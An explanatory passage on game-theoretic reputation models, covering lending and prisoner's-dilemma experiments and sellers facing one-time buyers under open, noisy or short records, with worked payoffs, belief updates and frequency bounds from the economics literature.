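Kreps and Wilson also have to exclude equilibria in which a fight makes competitors think the store is less likely to be tough. They do this by requiring that fighting never damage a reputation for toughness. The equilibrium outcome is then unique, except when the starting belief exactly equals one of the thresholds.

The borrower's payoffs don't affect the timetable as long as he is patient enough. A borrower with a conscience too weak to prevent default on a single loan would start to risk default at the same point as a self-interested one. The lender's caution affects the timetable a lot. If the lender needed a 0.9 chance of repayment, the self-interested borrower would first risk default with 34 loans left instead of six.

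### Lending in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had people play a lending game of this kind for eight rounds at a time. Most borrowers earned more by defaulting, but the experimenters set a small probability that a borrower would earn more by repaying. After many repetitions, play roughly matched the theory's predictions, except that borrowers repaid more often than predicted and continued repaying until later in the game.

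Camerer and Weigelt explain the extra repayment by supposing that lenders came to the laboratory already believing there was a further 17% chance that a borrower would prefer to repay. If they did, the borrowers' behaviour was rational. In the example above, raising the lender's belief by that much, from 0.03 to 0.2, would move the first risk of default from six loans before the end to three.

This "homemade" belief could reflect real honesty among the borrowers, or it could be only a number that makes the theory fit. Ochs and Neral (1992) tested it in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building* by repeating the experiment. With the same payoffs, they got much the same results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically but not in the direction the theory predicts, and homemade beliefs could not explain this. Their data also implied a homemade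 belief of a different size from Camerer and Weigelt's. So people repay early and default late, but an observer could not safely use the theory's timetable to decide whether a particular borrower was honest.

The honest borrowers in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment were people whose payoffs rewarded repayment, but who could still make mistakes. *An experimental study of the repeated trust game with incomplete information* (Anderhub, Güth and Engelmann, 1999) used a robot that always rewards trust, which makes it strictly a fixed-rule agent.

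### Learning when to stop cooperating

For a long time, experiments on the prisoner's dilemma with a known last round seemed to contradict each other. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues directly and found it seemed to predict behaviour well. In their ten-round games, people cooperated more with experience. First-round cooperation rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the last, and the average first defection moved from round 1.5 to round 5.5. In some shorter games that other researchers ran, people defected earlier with experience, as backward induction would suggest.

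These figures come from *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), which reanalysed five experiments with 340 participants and then reported a larger new one. In the new experiment, students played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. Some students knew that every game would last four rounds, and others knew that every game would last eight. Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In an easy version, betrayal paid 63 and left the victim with 22. In a difficult version, it paid 87 and left the victim with 5.

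The table's second column shows how likely a player must think it is that the partner will play grim trigger, rather than always defect, for grim trigger to be worth trying.

| Version | Belief needed | Cooperated in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperated in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperated in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
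| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it. Many researchers had supposed instead that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperation would require the same belief in the difficult eight-round game as in the easy four-round game. First-round cooperation did not differ statistically between the two, although the eight-round game takes twice as many steps of reasoning.

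They also found out why earlier studies disagreed. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With experience, most people settle on a threshold strategy: they cooperate until a chosen round, unless somebody defects first, and defect from then on. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. This learning increases cooperation in the early rounds, but the chosen round also moves earlier, because someone who expects the partner to defect from round five does best to defect from round four. People were going through the steps of backward induction very slowly. In the easy eight-round game, the most common point of breakdown after the first round came about one round earlier for every ten games played.

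Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated many more games. In the easy eight-round version, more than 80% of players were still cooperating in the first round after 1,000 games, while in the other versions cooperation soon fell below 10%. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) had reported something similar in evolutionary simulations, where partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before exploitation eventually wiped out cooperation.

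The round in which someone defects is therefore a poor measure of character. The same person may cooperate until round seven in one game and, twenty games later, only until round five, simply because they have learned that other people defect earlier than expected. Kreps and colleagues' model does not include this kind of learning between games.

No participant in the experiment followed a fixed rule of always cooperating, either. Even the most cooperative participant defected at least 34 times, including at least 15 times in the last ten games. When Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative people from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only a little faster. The 3 or 4% who cooperated in the last round do not include conditional cooperators who expected the other player to defect, so the figure does not measure how many players were trust-preserving. Distinguishing those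 conditional cooperators from self-interested players requires an experiment that isolates motive in the last round.

### What if the doubt is about some other kind of agent?

The models above all assume that the rare agent is honest, tough or a tit-for-tat player. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that models with other kinds of rare agent can predict any of the average payoffs that the folk theorem allows in an endless game, however unlikely players think the rare agent is.

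For example, suppose players in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma suspect that a partner might be committed to taking turns exploiting each other, and to defecting forever if anyone departs from this. Taking turns yields higher payoffs than mutual defection, so a self-interested player has good reason to imitate such an agent, and the two might take turns until near the end. A small doubt is enough to make self-interested players imitate the kind of agent they suspect they are facing, but it leads to cooperation only if that kind of agent is cooperative.

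Fudenberg and Maskin themselves reply that some kinds of agent are more plausible than others, and that one can argue for or against an equilibrium on that basis. A borrower who always repays is more plausible than a player devoted to taking turns. The laboratory evidence supports this only in part. Embrey and colleagues estimate that tit-for-tat was the most popular strategy early on in the easy eight-round game, but later most people used threshold strategies.

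Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, tries to explain where the unusual agents come from. The model puts self-interested and tit-for-tat players into an evolutionary process, which produces the uncertainty that Kreps and colleagues assumed. Mailath and Samuelson prefer not to restrict the possible types much. For a long-lived seller facing a stream of one-time buyers, some results need only a small chance that the seller is committed to honesty, and they still hold if buyers think the seller might be one of several other types.

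The objection does not affect the last round of the prisoner's dilemma. A self-interested player defects in round 100, whatever kind of agent it imitated in the first 99.

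## A seller with an open record and a stream of one-time buyers

A shop may serve thousands of customers who never come back. None of them can punish it later, and none would give something up today to influence its future behavior. But if every customer can look up how the shop treated earlier ones, later customers can punish it for treating them badly, as a long-term partner would.

Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, studies such a seller with the product-choice game. A long-lived seller chooses high or low effort. At the same moment a buyer, who will buy only once, chooses between an expensive product and a cheap one. The seller's payoff comes first:

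| | Buyer chooses expensive | Buyer chooses cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A buyer trusts the seller by choosing the expensive product, and the seller betrays that trust by making low effort. Low effort always earns the seller 1 more than high effort. A buyer who expects high effort with probability p gets 3p from the expensive product and 1 + p from the cheap one, so he should trust the seller only if p is at least one half. If they met only once, the seller would make low effort, the buyer would choose the cheap product, and both would get 1. Here, each buyer sees every earlier choice of effort without error.

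### Matching an honest seller forever

Suppose buyers choose the expensive product as long as the seller has always made high effort, and the cheap one otherwise. This works like grim trigger. The seller earns 2 in every round if it keeps making high effort, or 3 once and then 1 in every later round if it switches to low effort, so it prefers high effort if δ is at least 0.5. The threat is credible even though buyers don't care about the future, because buyers who expect low effort are better off with the cheap product.

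Mailath then makes buyers uncertain about what kind of seller they face. They might think there is a 1% chance that the seller is committed to high effort, a 20% chance that it is committed to low effort, and a 79% chance that it is strategic. If δ is at least 0.5, there is still an equilibrium in which the strategic seller chooses high effort in every round. High effort in the first round rules out a seller committed to low effort, which raises the probability of a seller committed to high effort from 1% to 1.25%. The probability then stays there because both remaining types choose high effort in every round.

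The two sellers have the same record but different strategies. If each made low effort once by mistake, the strategic seller would continue with low effort because it would expect no more trust, while the committed seller would return to high effort. In Mailath's equilibrium, a buyer could also reveal the difference by choosing the cheap product for no reason, because the strategic seller would take this as the end of trust and stop making an effort. In another equilibrium, everybody ignores such a buyer, so his choice would reveal nothing.

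As in the prisoner's dilemma, a conscience lowers the threshold for δ. An internal penalty of 0.5 for betraying a buyer reduces it from 1/2 to 1/3.

High effort forever is one equilibrium among many. If buyers are sure that the seller is strategic, low effort forever is another, and when δ is at least 0.5 the seller's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 2. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) proved a folk theorem for long-lived players who face short-lived ones. The short-lived players always do what is best for them in the current period, which limits the possible outcomes but still leaves a wide range.

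### How often high effort can surprise buyers

A small chance that the seller is honest rules out the equilibria that are bad for a patient seller. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved this in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* without working out what the seller actually does. They needed to know only what the seller could earn by making high effort in every round.

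Suppose buyers start with a 0.01 probability that the seller is committed to high effort. A buyer chooses the cheap product only if he thinks the probability of high effort is at most 0.5. If the seller then makes high effort, the probability that the seller is committed at least doubles, because Bayes' rule divides it by the probability the buyer gave to high effort. This can happen at most six times, since six doublings raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.64. After that, every buyer expects high effort with a probability of at least 0.64 and chooses the expensive product.

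The worst case for the seller is that all six surprises come at the start. It then gets 0 for six rounds and 2 in every later round, an average of 2δ⁶, or about 1.88 when δ is 0.99. Since the seller can guarantee itself this average, it can't earn less in any equilibrium. Low effort forever would earn it only 1, so that is no longer an equilibrium once δ is above about 0.89.

In *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) gives the general rule that the number of surprises is at most the logarithm of the starting probability divided by the logarithm of the chance that buyers need. Even a very rare honest seller makes a large difference:

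| Starting probability of a committed seller | Most surprises possible | Lowest average payoff, δ = 0.99 | Lowest average payoff, δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

Mailath shows that if the strategic seller never randomises, buyers know that the seller is committed the first time they see high effort when they expected low effort from a strategic seller. The lowest payoff is then 2δ. Buyers need as many as six such surprises only if they keep thinking that a strategic seller might well have made high effort too.

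Buyers may also suspect odder kinds of seller, such as one that exerts high effort only every other round, or one that behaves well until some date and never again. The count stays the same as long as buyers give some probability to the seller being honest. The honest seller may also follow a rule other than high effort. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) apply the same reasoning to a player who announces an action and may be of a type that always keeps its word. They find that if the player must announce before knowing which actions will be possible, its reputation may fall on average even if it keeps every promise it can.

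Wolitzky points out that constant high effort convinces buyers that high effort will continue, but not necessarily that the seller is committed to it. In the equilibrium where the strategic seller matches the honest one forever, no buyer is ever surprised, and the probability they assign to the seller being honest stays at 1.25%.

The count requires buyers to see what the seller does even when they don't trust it. In a game that Mailath and Samuelson describe, the buyer first decides whether to buy, and the seller chooses its effort only if the buyer buys. In one equilibrium, every buyer refuses, so the seller never gets to surprise anyone and earns nothing, even though buyers think it may be honest. The borrower in the lending game was in the same position after a refusal.

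The bound is also of no use if the seller is likely to go out of business before buyers stop being surprised. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games in which a player's actions may end the whole relationship early, as when a successful attack on a currency topples the central bank.

The argument also does not carry over to a single buyer who returns every day. Wolitzky explains that such a buyer might suspect that the seller will behave well only until he starts to trust it, and then turn on him. Good conduct before that point cannot disprove this. A one-time buyer does not have this worry, because he will be gone before the seller can react to his choice.

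### The same profit from very different conduct

A patient strategic seller that always makes high effort earns 2 per round. It can also earn about 2 by starting with low effort, which proves that it isn't committed to high effort. Buyers then choose the expensive product, and the seller makes high effort half the time, just often enough for them to buy. After each betrayal, buyers choose the cheap product for about one round before they trust the seller again. The seller gains 1 from the betrayal and loses about 1 from the round of distrust, so it is willing to randomise.

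In the long run, this seller honours buyers' trust in a third of rounds, betrays it in a third, and isn't trusted in the remaining third. It earns 2, 3 and 1 in these rounds respectively, an average of 2. The buyers get 3, 0 and 1, an average of about 1.33, compared with 3 from a seller that always made high effort. The seller is no worse off for showing on the first day that it isn't honest.

Li and Pei prove that a very patient strategic seller cannot make high effort any less often than this. Their formula for the lowest discounted frequency is

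F* = γ(1 − c)/(1 − γc).

Here γ, the lowest probability of high effort at which buyers will choose the expensive product, is 1/2. The term c is the cost of effort divided by what the seller gains when a buyer chooses the expensive product instead of the cheap one. Effort costs 3 − 2 = 1 and the gain is 3 − 1 = 2, so c is also 1/2. The formula gives F* = 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.

The same number follows from two requirements. Buyers must be willing to buy, so in rounds when they choose the expensive product the seller has to make high effort at least half the time. If it makes no more than that, it averages 2.5 in those rounds. In the other rounds it makes low effort and gets 1. But the seller could earn about 2 by imitating the honest one, so it must earn at least that much overall. If q is the share of rounds in which buyers trust it, then

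2.5q + 1(1 − q) ≥ 2,

so q is at least 2/3. High effort in half of those rounds makes 1/3 of all rounds.

The harder part of Li and Pei's proof shows that, however patient the seller is, every frequency from F* to 1 is close to the seller's frequency of high effort in some equilibrium. This holds whatever probability buyers initially give to the seller being honest, as long as they aren't certain. Greater patience therefore narrows the range of what the seller can earn but doesn't make its conduct easier to predict.

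More demanding buyers force the strategic seller to behave more like the honest one. Li and Pei suggest that a government could make buyers more demanding by subsidising the cheap product. The table applies their formula to a subsidy paid to the buyer, measured in the same units as the payoffs.

| Subsidy on the cheap product | Chance of high effort that buyers need | Lowest frequency of high effort |
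|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 90% |
| More than 1 | No chance is enough | 0% |

With a subsidy above 1, buyers always choose the cheap product, so the strategic seller has no reason to make any effort. Li and Pei find the same reversal in the chain-store game, where the store fights more often if competitors receive a small subsidy but stops fighting if the subsidy is large. A higher cost of effort reduces the lowest frequency, which falls to about 9% if c rises to 0.9 with no subsidy.

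At the top of the range, the strategic seller behaves exactly like the honest one. This result depends on which other types of seller buyers think possible. Li and Pei allow for several committed types, but each must follow a rule without randomising. Suppose buyers also see a small chance that the seller is committed to making high effort with probability two thirds. They would choose the expensive product from such a seller, which would then earn 2⅓ on average. Mailath and Samuelson show that a patient strategic seller can secure nearly that much by imitating this type. Constant high effort never earns more than 2, so a sufficiently patient strategic seller would no longer choose it.

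A patient strategic seller could then make high effort at most about two thirds of the time, because a round of high effort earns at most 2 and a round of low effort earns at most 3. The seller will imitate an honest one perfectly forever only if buyers rule out the possibility that the seller is mostly honest.

### When every seller gains from betrayal

Pei drops the assumption, which critics may doubt, that some sellers are committed to high effort whatever they lose by it. In his trust game, every seller is tempted to betray buyers, and sellers differ only in θ, the amount they give up by honouring trust. Buyers again trust the seller only if there is at least an even chance that the seller will honour their trust.

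Suppose one self-interested seller has θ = 0.4, and another seller has the same costs but also an inner penalty of 0.25 for betrayal. Rescaling the second seller's payoffs as before shows that it acts like a self-interested seller with θ = 0.2. The penalty is too small to make it trust-preserving at these stakes, but buyers are better off meeting it than the first seller.

If buyers knew θ, the most a seller could earn on average would be 1 − θ, which is 0.8 for the seller with a conscience and 0.6 for the other. When they don't know it, the highest average payoff a patient seller can approach in equilibrium is

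(1 − γθ)(1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁),

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers think possible. The self-interested seller can now earn about 0.71, because buyers may take it for the other one. The seller with a conscience still earns 0.8, since it has nobody better to imitate.

To earn more than 0.6, the self-interested seller must betray buyers repeatedly without losing their trust. Pei constructs an equilibrium in which this is possible because both types of seller randomise, so one betrayal barely lowers the seller's reputation. Reputation is now the probability that the seller has a conscience. With one set of constants that the construction allows, and a starting reputation of 50%, the seller with a conscience honours trust 52% of the time and the self-interested seller 48%. Reputation then rises to 52% if the seller honours trust and falls to 48% if it betrays the buyer.

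Thirteen honoured transactions in a row raise the seller's reputation to 99%. The self-interested seller then betrays the next buyer for certain. The seller with a conscience also betrays that buyer about 11% of the time, so after a betrayal buyers still think it 92% likely that the seller has a conscience. This lets the self-interested seller begin to rebuild its reputation. If the seller honours trust a fourteenth time instead, buyers know that it has a conscience.

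This learning phase ends when buyers have become certain or the seller has used up the betrayals it is allowed. From then on, buyers trust the seller in some rounds and not in others. Both kinds of seller honour trust whenever they receive it, because a betrayal would now end trust for good. In the lending game, the self-interested borrower revealed itself near the end. Here the sellers differ early and act alike later, so examining only the last thousand transactions would show no difference between them. The learning phase gets longer without limit as δ approaches 1.

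Pei argues that such slow changes in reputation fit findings from online markets, where one recent bad rating has little effect on the sales or prices of a seller with many good ones. If buyers believed that good sellers never cheat, a single proven case of cheating would destroy a seller's reputation.

Even the better seller cannot follow a fixed rule in the equilibria that are best for sellers. If it always honoured trust, the first betrayal would expose the self-interested seller, which could then earn no more than 0.6 on average. Pei shows that this holds even if effort costs the better seller nothing.

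Pei's theorem on action frequencies also concerns these best equilibria. With γ = 1/2, every patient seller except the highest-cost one honours trust about as often as it betrays it, or more often. Every patient seller except the lowest-cost one honours trust about as often as it betrays it, or less often. So if there are only two possible sellers, both may honour and betray trust about equally often, and the weak conscience may make no difference to these totals.

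If buyers instead think the cost could be 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, sellers with costs of 0.4 and 0.5 must satisfy both conditions. Each honours trust in about 44% of rounds, betrays it in 44% and receives none in 11%, with early rounds weighted more heavily. These figures depend on γ and on the lowest cost that buyers think possible, but not on the seller's own cost. A researcher could therefore use them to estimate that lowest cost, but not to tell these two sellers apart.

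### Testing the predictions on real sellers

Li and Pei give three reasons why predictions about reputation are hard to test. First, researchers don't know which equilibrium a seller and its buyers are playing, and depending on the equilibrium, a strategic seller in the product-choice game could choose high effort in a third of rounds or in all of them. Second, researchers usually observe a seller's actions but not its earnings, and most results that hold in every equilibrium, including Levine and Fudenberg's, are about earnings. Third, when a seller randomises, researchers see its choices but not the probabilities behind them.

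The frequency formula deals with the first two problems because it holds in every equilibrium if the seller is patient enough, and a researcher needs to estimate only γ and c. For the third, Li and Pei propose studying a chain store with branches in many separate towns, where customers hear only about their own branch. This assumption may be realistic in developing countries where people rely on word of mouth. A researcher can then use the distribution of the chain's choices across towns to approximate the probabilities, which can't be observed in any single town.

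Suppose γ and c are both 1/2, and the chain exerts high effort 20% of the time across all towns, with early rounds weighted more heavily. That is below 1/3, the minimum the theory of a patient strategic seller allows, so the theory must be wrong here. A frequency of 60% would fit the theory and show that the chain is not committed to high effort. If the chain exerted high effort every time in every town, it could be either kind of seller. Data from more towns would not settle which, because a strategic chain may imitate a committed one perfectly in all of them.

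Many researchers have only one seller's record. They cannot use it to test Li and Pei's formula, because the formula gives an average over everything that might have happened. Pei's frequencies apply to every course of action that is optimal for the seller, so researchers can test them with one long record. But they must then assume that the seller and its buyers have settled on an equilibrium that is nearly the best possible for sellers. If buyers had settled on never trusting anyone, which is also an equilibrium in Pei's game, the record would be empty.

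## A seller whose conduct shows only through noisy results

When buyers see only results, as a doctor's patients see only whether they recover, a seller can pass off a betrayal as bad luck. But buyers may also blame the seller when the bad luck is real.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson 2003, published in *Econometrica* in 2004) studies such a seller in the product-choice game. Buyers no longer see the seller's effort, only a public result that is good with probability p after high effort and q after low effort. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, for example, a buyer who chooses the expensive product gets about 3.43 from a good result and −0.86 from a bad one, which still averages 3 after high effort and 0 after low effort. Because his payoff depends only on the result, he learns nothing more about effort from it.

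Buyers again think there is a small chance that the seller is committed to high effort. By the theorem, if the seller is in fact strategic, then in every equilibrium the chance buyers assign to its being committed falls to zero with probability one. Unlike with an open record, a long enough relationship separates the strategic seller from the committed one.

### What accidents cost

If buyers know that the seller is strategic, they have to react to bad results, because otherwise the seller would have no reason to make an effort. They have to do this even though high effort also produces a bad result 10% of the time. Low effort gains the seller 1 and raises the chance of a bad result by 0.7, so each bad result must reduce the seller's later payoffs by at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

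A very patient seller loses just that much if each bad result leads to an average of about 1.7 rounds in which buyers choose the cheap product and the seller makes low effort. The seller then makes high effort in 86% of all rounds and earns 1.86 on average, the most it can earn in any equilibrium. It would earn 2 if buyers could see its effort. Cripps and colleagues give the general formula for this maximum as 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q). Noisier results can make trust impossible. If p is 2/3 and q is 1/3, the formula gives 1, and Mailath and Samuelson note that the only equilibrium outcome is low effort in every round.

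A small chance that the seller is committed lets a patient strategic seller earn more than this. As before, it can imitate the committed seller until buyers come to expect that behavior, though this takes longer because a good result is weaker evidence than visible effort. If buyers start with a 1% probability that the seller is committed, Mailath and Samuelson's method gives an average of fewer than 16 rounds of distrust with noisy results, compared with at most six with an open record. With δ = 0.999, the seller is therefore guaranteed an average payoff of at least 1.97, more than it could earn from buyers who knew its type.

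### Why the strategic seller has to shirk

Suppose that in some round buyers are sure a strategic seller would make high effort, as a committed one would. A bad result is then equally likely from either type, so it doesn't change buyers' beliefs about which type they face. If their later choices depend only on those beliefs, the result doesn't change those choices either. The strategic seller then gains nothing from high effort and would do better to shirk, so buyers were wrong to be sure it would make that effort.

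In equilibria of this kind, the strategic seller must therefore choose low effort with some probability in every round. Its results are slightly worse on average than a committed seller's, so buyers who see enough of them will learn which type of seller they face.

In other equilibria, buyers also react to results for reasons unrelated to the seller's type. The buyers above, for example, punished every bad result even though they already knew the seller was strategic. Such punishments can ensure that a strategic seller chooses high effort in some rounds, and buyers learn nothing about the seller's type from those rounds. Cripps and colleagues prove that this can't continue forever either.

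The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the buyers' belief settled at 30% and stayed there. Results would keep moving it if the two sellers behaved differently, so buyers must expect both to behave alike from then on. They are then almost certain of high effort and choose the expensive product even after bad results, since a one-time buyer gains nothing by punishing the seller. The seller sees the same public record, so it knows that a bad result won't drive buyers away for a long time. Low effort earns it 1 more today, so it shirks. But buyers can follow this reasoning too, so they would not have expected both sellers to behave alike.

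A single lapse does very little damage to the seller's reputation. Suppose buyers see a 50% chance that the seller is committed to high effort, and expect a strategic seller to shirk 1% of the time. A good result then raises their belief to 50.2%, and a bad one lowers it to 48.3%. Shirking once makes a bad result 70 percentage points more likely, so it lowers the seller's reputation by 1.3 points on average. Buyers still think high effort is over 99% likely and keep choosing the expensive product.

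Repeated lapses do not always reveal that a seller is strategic, because the evidence from each round shrinks roughly with the square of the probability of shirking. A seller that shirked with probability 5% in the first round, 2.5% in the second, 1.7% in the third and so on would shirk infinitely often, but all its results together would be expected to favour the strategic explanation by only about 1.01 to 1, so buyers would never find out. The theorem rules this pattern out because buyers so sure of high effort would ignore bad results, which would give the seller an incentive to shirk more.

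### When imitation can still last

The theorem requires that a committed seller can also have bad results. Suppose instead that high effort never fails, so p = 1, while q is still 0.2. A bad result then proves low effort, so buyers can permanently stop trusting the seller after the first one without risk of punishing a seller that made high effort. If buyers do this, a strategic seller prefers to make high effort in every round when δ is at least 5/9. It can therefore match the committed seller forever, even though buyers never see its effort.

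Buyers must also be able to infer effort from how often each result occurs, and they must have only one best reply to the committed seller. A seller committed to high effort exactly half the time fails the last requirement, because buyers are then indifferent between the two products. They could always choose the expensive one after a good result and choose it 21% of the time after a bad one. At δ = 0.9, this makes the strategic seller indifferent between high and low effort, so it too can exert high effort half the time, forever. If the committed seller exerts high effort even slightly more than half the time, buyers have a single best reply and the theorem applies again.

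It applies even to an open record if the committed seller randomises, for example by making high effort with probability 3/4. Each choice buyers see is then only a noisy sign of the seller's rule.

The result also assumes that the seller discounts the future and that its type stays the same. Without discounting, even a tiny loss of reputation could outweigh today's gain if its effects lasted long enough. If types change over time, buyers' doubts can persist.

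*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) adds that the honest seller could have different payoffs instead of a fixed rule, such as payoffs that include a conscience, as long as they lead it to keep making high effort in equilibrium. A weak conscience may not be enough. With an inner penalty of 0.5, low effort is still the better choice in a single round, and if this seller and a self-interested one both end up making low effort, buyers cannot tell them apart by their results. Pei points out that buyers in his game may also never learn the seller's type if different types use the same strategy, but that they can then predict exactly what the seller will do.

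### High earnings before buyers find out

The strategic seller in the example is guaranteed a discounted average payoff of at least 1.97, even though buyers are sure to learn eventually that it is strategic. Both are possible because the average depends mostly on the early rounds. Even at δ = 0.99, rounds after the 480th customer carry less than 1% of the total weight.

Mailath and Samuelson explain that the two results take their limits in a different order. The payoff result holds the buyers' starting belief fixed and describes what a sufficiently patient seller can earn, while the theorem holds the seller's patience fixed and describes what buyers believe after a very long time. As buyers become less convinced that the seller is committed, the average payoff the seller can count on from then on falls. With δ = 0.999, it stays above 1.86 until buyers put the chance that the seller is committed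 below about one in a billion. With δ = 0.99, it drops below 1.86 once they put that chance below 12%. A lucky run of good results can restore the seller's reputation for a while, but such runs become rarer with time.

Buyers may also learn the seller's type from something other than its results, such as what former employees say about it. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model in which buyers see effort perfectly and also receive a noisy report on the seller's type in every round, whatever the seller does. After enough reports, buyers will almost certainly know the type. But if each report is right 60% of the time, a very patient strategic seller is still guaranteed an average payoff of nearly 1.77. High effort surprises buyers who expect low effort, which makes them much more willing to believe the seller is committed. If reports are right more than 78% of the time, this argument no longer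 guarantees the seller anything.

Trust doesn't have to end when buyers find out that the seller is strategic. Cripps and colleagues show that behaviour approaches an equilibrium of the game in which buyers know this. In the example, that could be the equilibrium in which a very patient seller makes high effort in 86% of rounds, or the one in which it makes low effort in every round. They also prove that, under a technical condition, there is an equilibrium in which the seller almost certainly ends up making low effort forever, even if it makes high effort for a long time first.

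Rounds that far away matter to the customers who buy in them, even though the seller may hardly care about them. They also matter to an observer who comes across an ongoing relationship and doesn't know how old it is.

### How many results it takes

The theorem does not specify how often the strategic seller shirks, so estimating the time needed requires assuming a rate. If the seller shirks 5% of the time, its share of good results is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 86.5%, compared with 90% for a committed seller.

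An observer can compare the two explanations by updating the odds after each result. A good result multiplies the odds that the seller is strategic by 0.865/0.9, or 0.96, and a bad one multiplies them by 0.135/0.1, or 1.35. It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply. If the seller really is strategic, the average change in the log odds per result is

0.865 × ln(0.865/0.9) + 0.135 × ln(0.135/0.1) ≈ 0.0062.

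This is the relative entropy of the two distributions, which Mailath and Samuelson use to measure how fast evidence builds up. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or about 3.0, and dividing that by 0.0062 gives about 480 results. If the seller is committed, it takes about 530 results to reach 20 to 1 in its favour.

| How often the strategic seller shirks | Its share of good results | Results needed for 20 to 1 |
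|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 7 |
| 20% | 76% | 37 |
| 10% | 83% | 130 |
| 5% | 86.5% | 480 |
| 1% | 89.3% | 11,200 |

When the rate of shirking is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of results needed to identify the seller. More noise also greatly increases that number. If p were 2/3 and q were 1/3, identifying a seller that shirked 5% of the time would take about 4,800 results. If the observer could see effort directly, the first lapse would identify the seller, after 20 rounds on average.

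These numbers are averages, and luck still matters. After 480 results from a seller that shirks 5% of the time, there is about a 12% chance that the evidence favours the hypothesis that the seller is committed. The conclusion also depends on what the observer believed at the start. If the evidence favours a strategic seller by 20 to 1, an observer who began with even odds would be 95% sure that the seller was strategic. An observer who began 99% sure that it was committed would put that chance at 17%.

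Strategic sellers need not shirk at a constant rate, and the theorem does not establish how long they can put off discovery. In their later paper, Cripps and colleagues prove that for any given game there is a date by which buyers have very probably learned the seller's type, whichever equilibrium the players are in, but they do not identify the date.

The result also extends to finite relationships with discounting. If the relationship is long enough, buyers learn by a certain date, and making the relationship longer does not delay that date. In the lending game, by contrast, a longer relationship only postponed the learning.

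### When the partner stays too

A returning partner may have private reasons for what he believes about the agent. For example, a firm's inferences about a competitor from market prices depend on its own output, which the competitor may not know. The competitor then can't tell when a lapse would do it little harm. Cripps and colleagues show that the theorem still holds under similar conditions. If the partner is convinced that the agent is committed and keeps acting on this belief, the agent eventually becomes confident that the partner will continue to do so, and can then take advantage of him.

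In a prisoner's dilemma with noisy results, a self-interested agent that imitates an unconditional cooperator can't keep its reputation for unconditional cooperation forever. The best reply to someone who always cooperates is always to defect, and a self-interested agent would not keep cooperating with a partner who did that.

Conditional cooperation is different. In a 2002 draft of their first paper, Cripps and colleagues point out that an agent can keep a permanent reputation for behaviour that would be an equilibrium even if its partner knew its type. Both types can then behave the same way, so the partner learns nothing about which type it faces.

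In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, the players can't see each other's moves, but both see a shared result. It is good 90% of the time if both cooperate and 20% of the time if one defects. They cooperate until a bad result, both defect for the next two rounds, and then cooperate again. Each punishment lowers each player's payoff by about 2.9 in present value. Defecting while the other cooperates gains 2 but makes a punishment 70 percentage points more likely, for an expected loss of about 2.04, so neither player gains by defecting. A one-round punishment would be too short to deter them.

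The two cooperate in about five rounds out of six, and each bad result that starts a punishment is an accident. A conditional cooperator that follows this rule on principle and a self-interested agent that follows it for profit would respond alike to every possible sequence of results, so an observer could never tell them apart under these conditions. If δ fell to 0.8, the self-interested agent would start defecting in the cooperative rounds, because two rounds of punishment would no longer outweigh the gain.

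## Records that are short, edited or incomplete

Buyers rarely see everything a seller has done. A review site may show only the last six months of reviews, a seller may pay an unhappy customer to delete a review, and a client who reads an adviser's old recommendations usually can't tell what the adviser knew at the time. Some of these gaps help a self-interested agent get away with betrayal, but others make it behave better than a full record would.

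### Buyers who remember only the last few rounds

Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, studies buyers who know how many times the seller chose high and low effort in the last K rounds, but not the order or how long the seller has been in business. The game is the product-choice game, except that effort must cost less when the buyer trusts the seller. Good customer service, for example, may be cheaper to provide for an expensive product that seldom breaks down. Suppose effort costs 1 when the buyer chooses the expensive product, as before, but 1.5 when he chooses the cheap one.

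Pei proves that a patient seller can then secure an average payoff close to 2 by always making high effort, even if buyers remember only one round. The proof depends on showing that a strategic seller never rebuilds a good reputation after giving it up.

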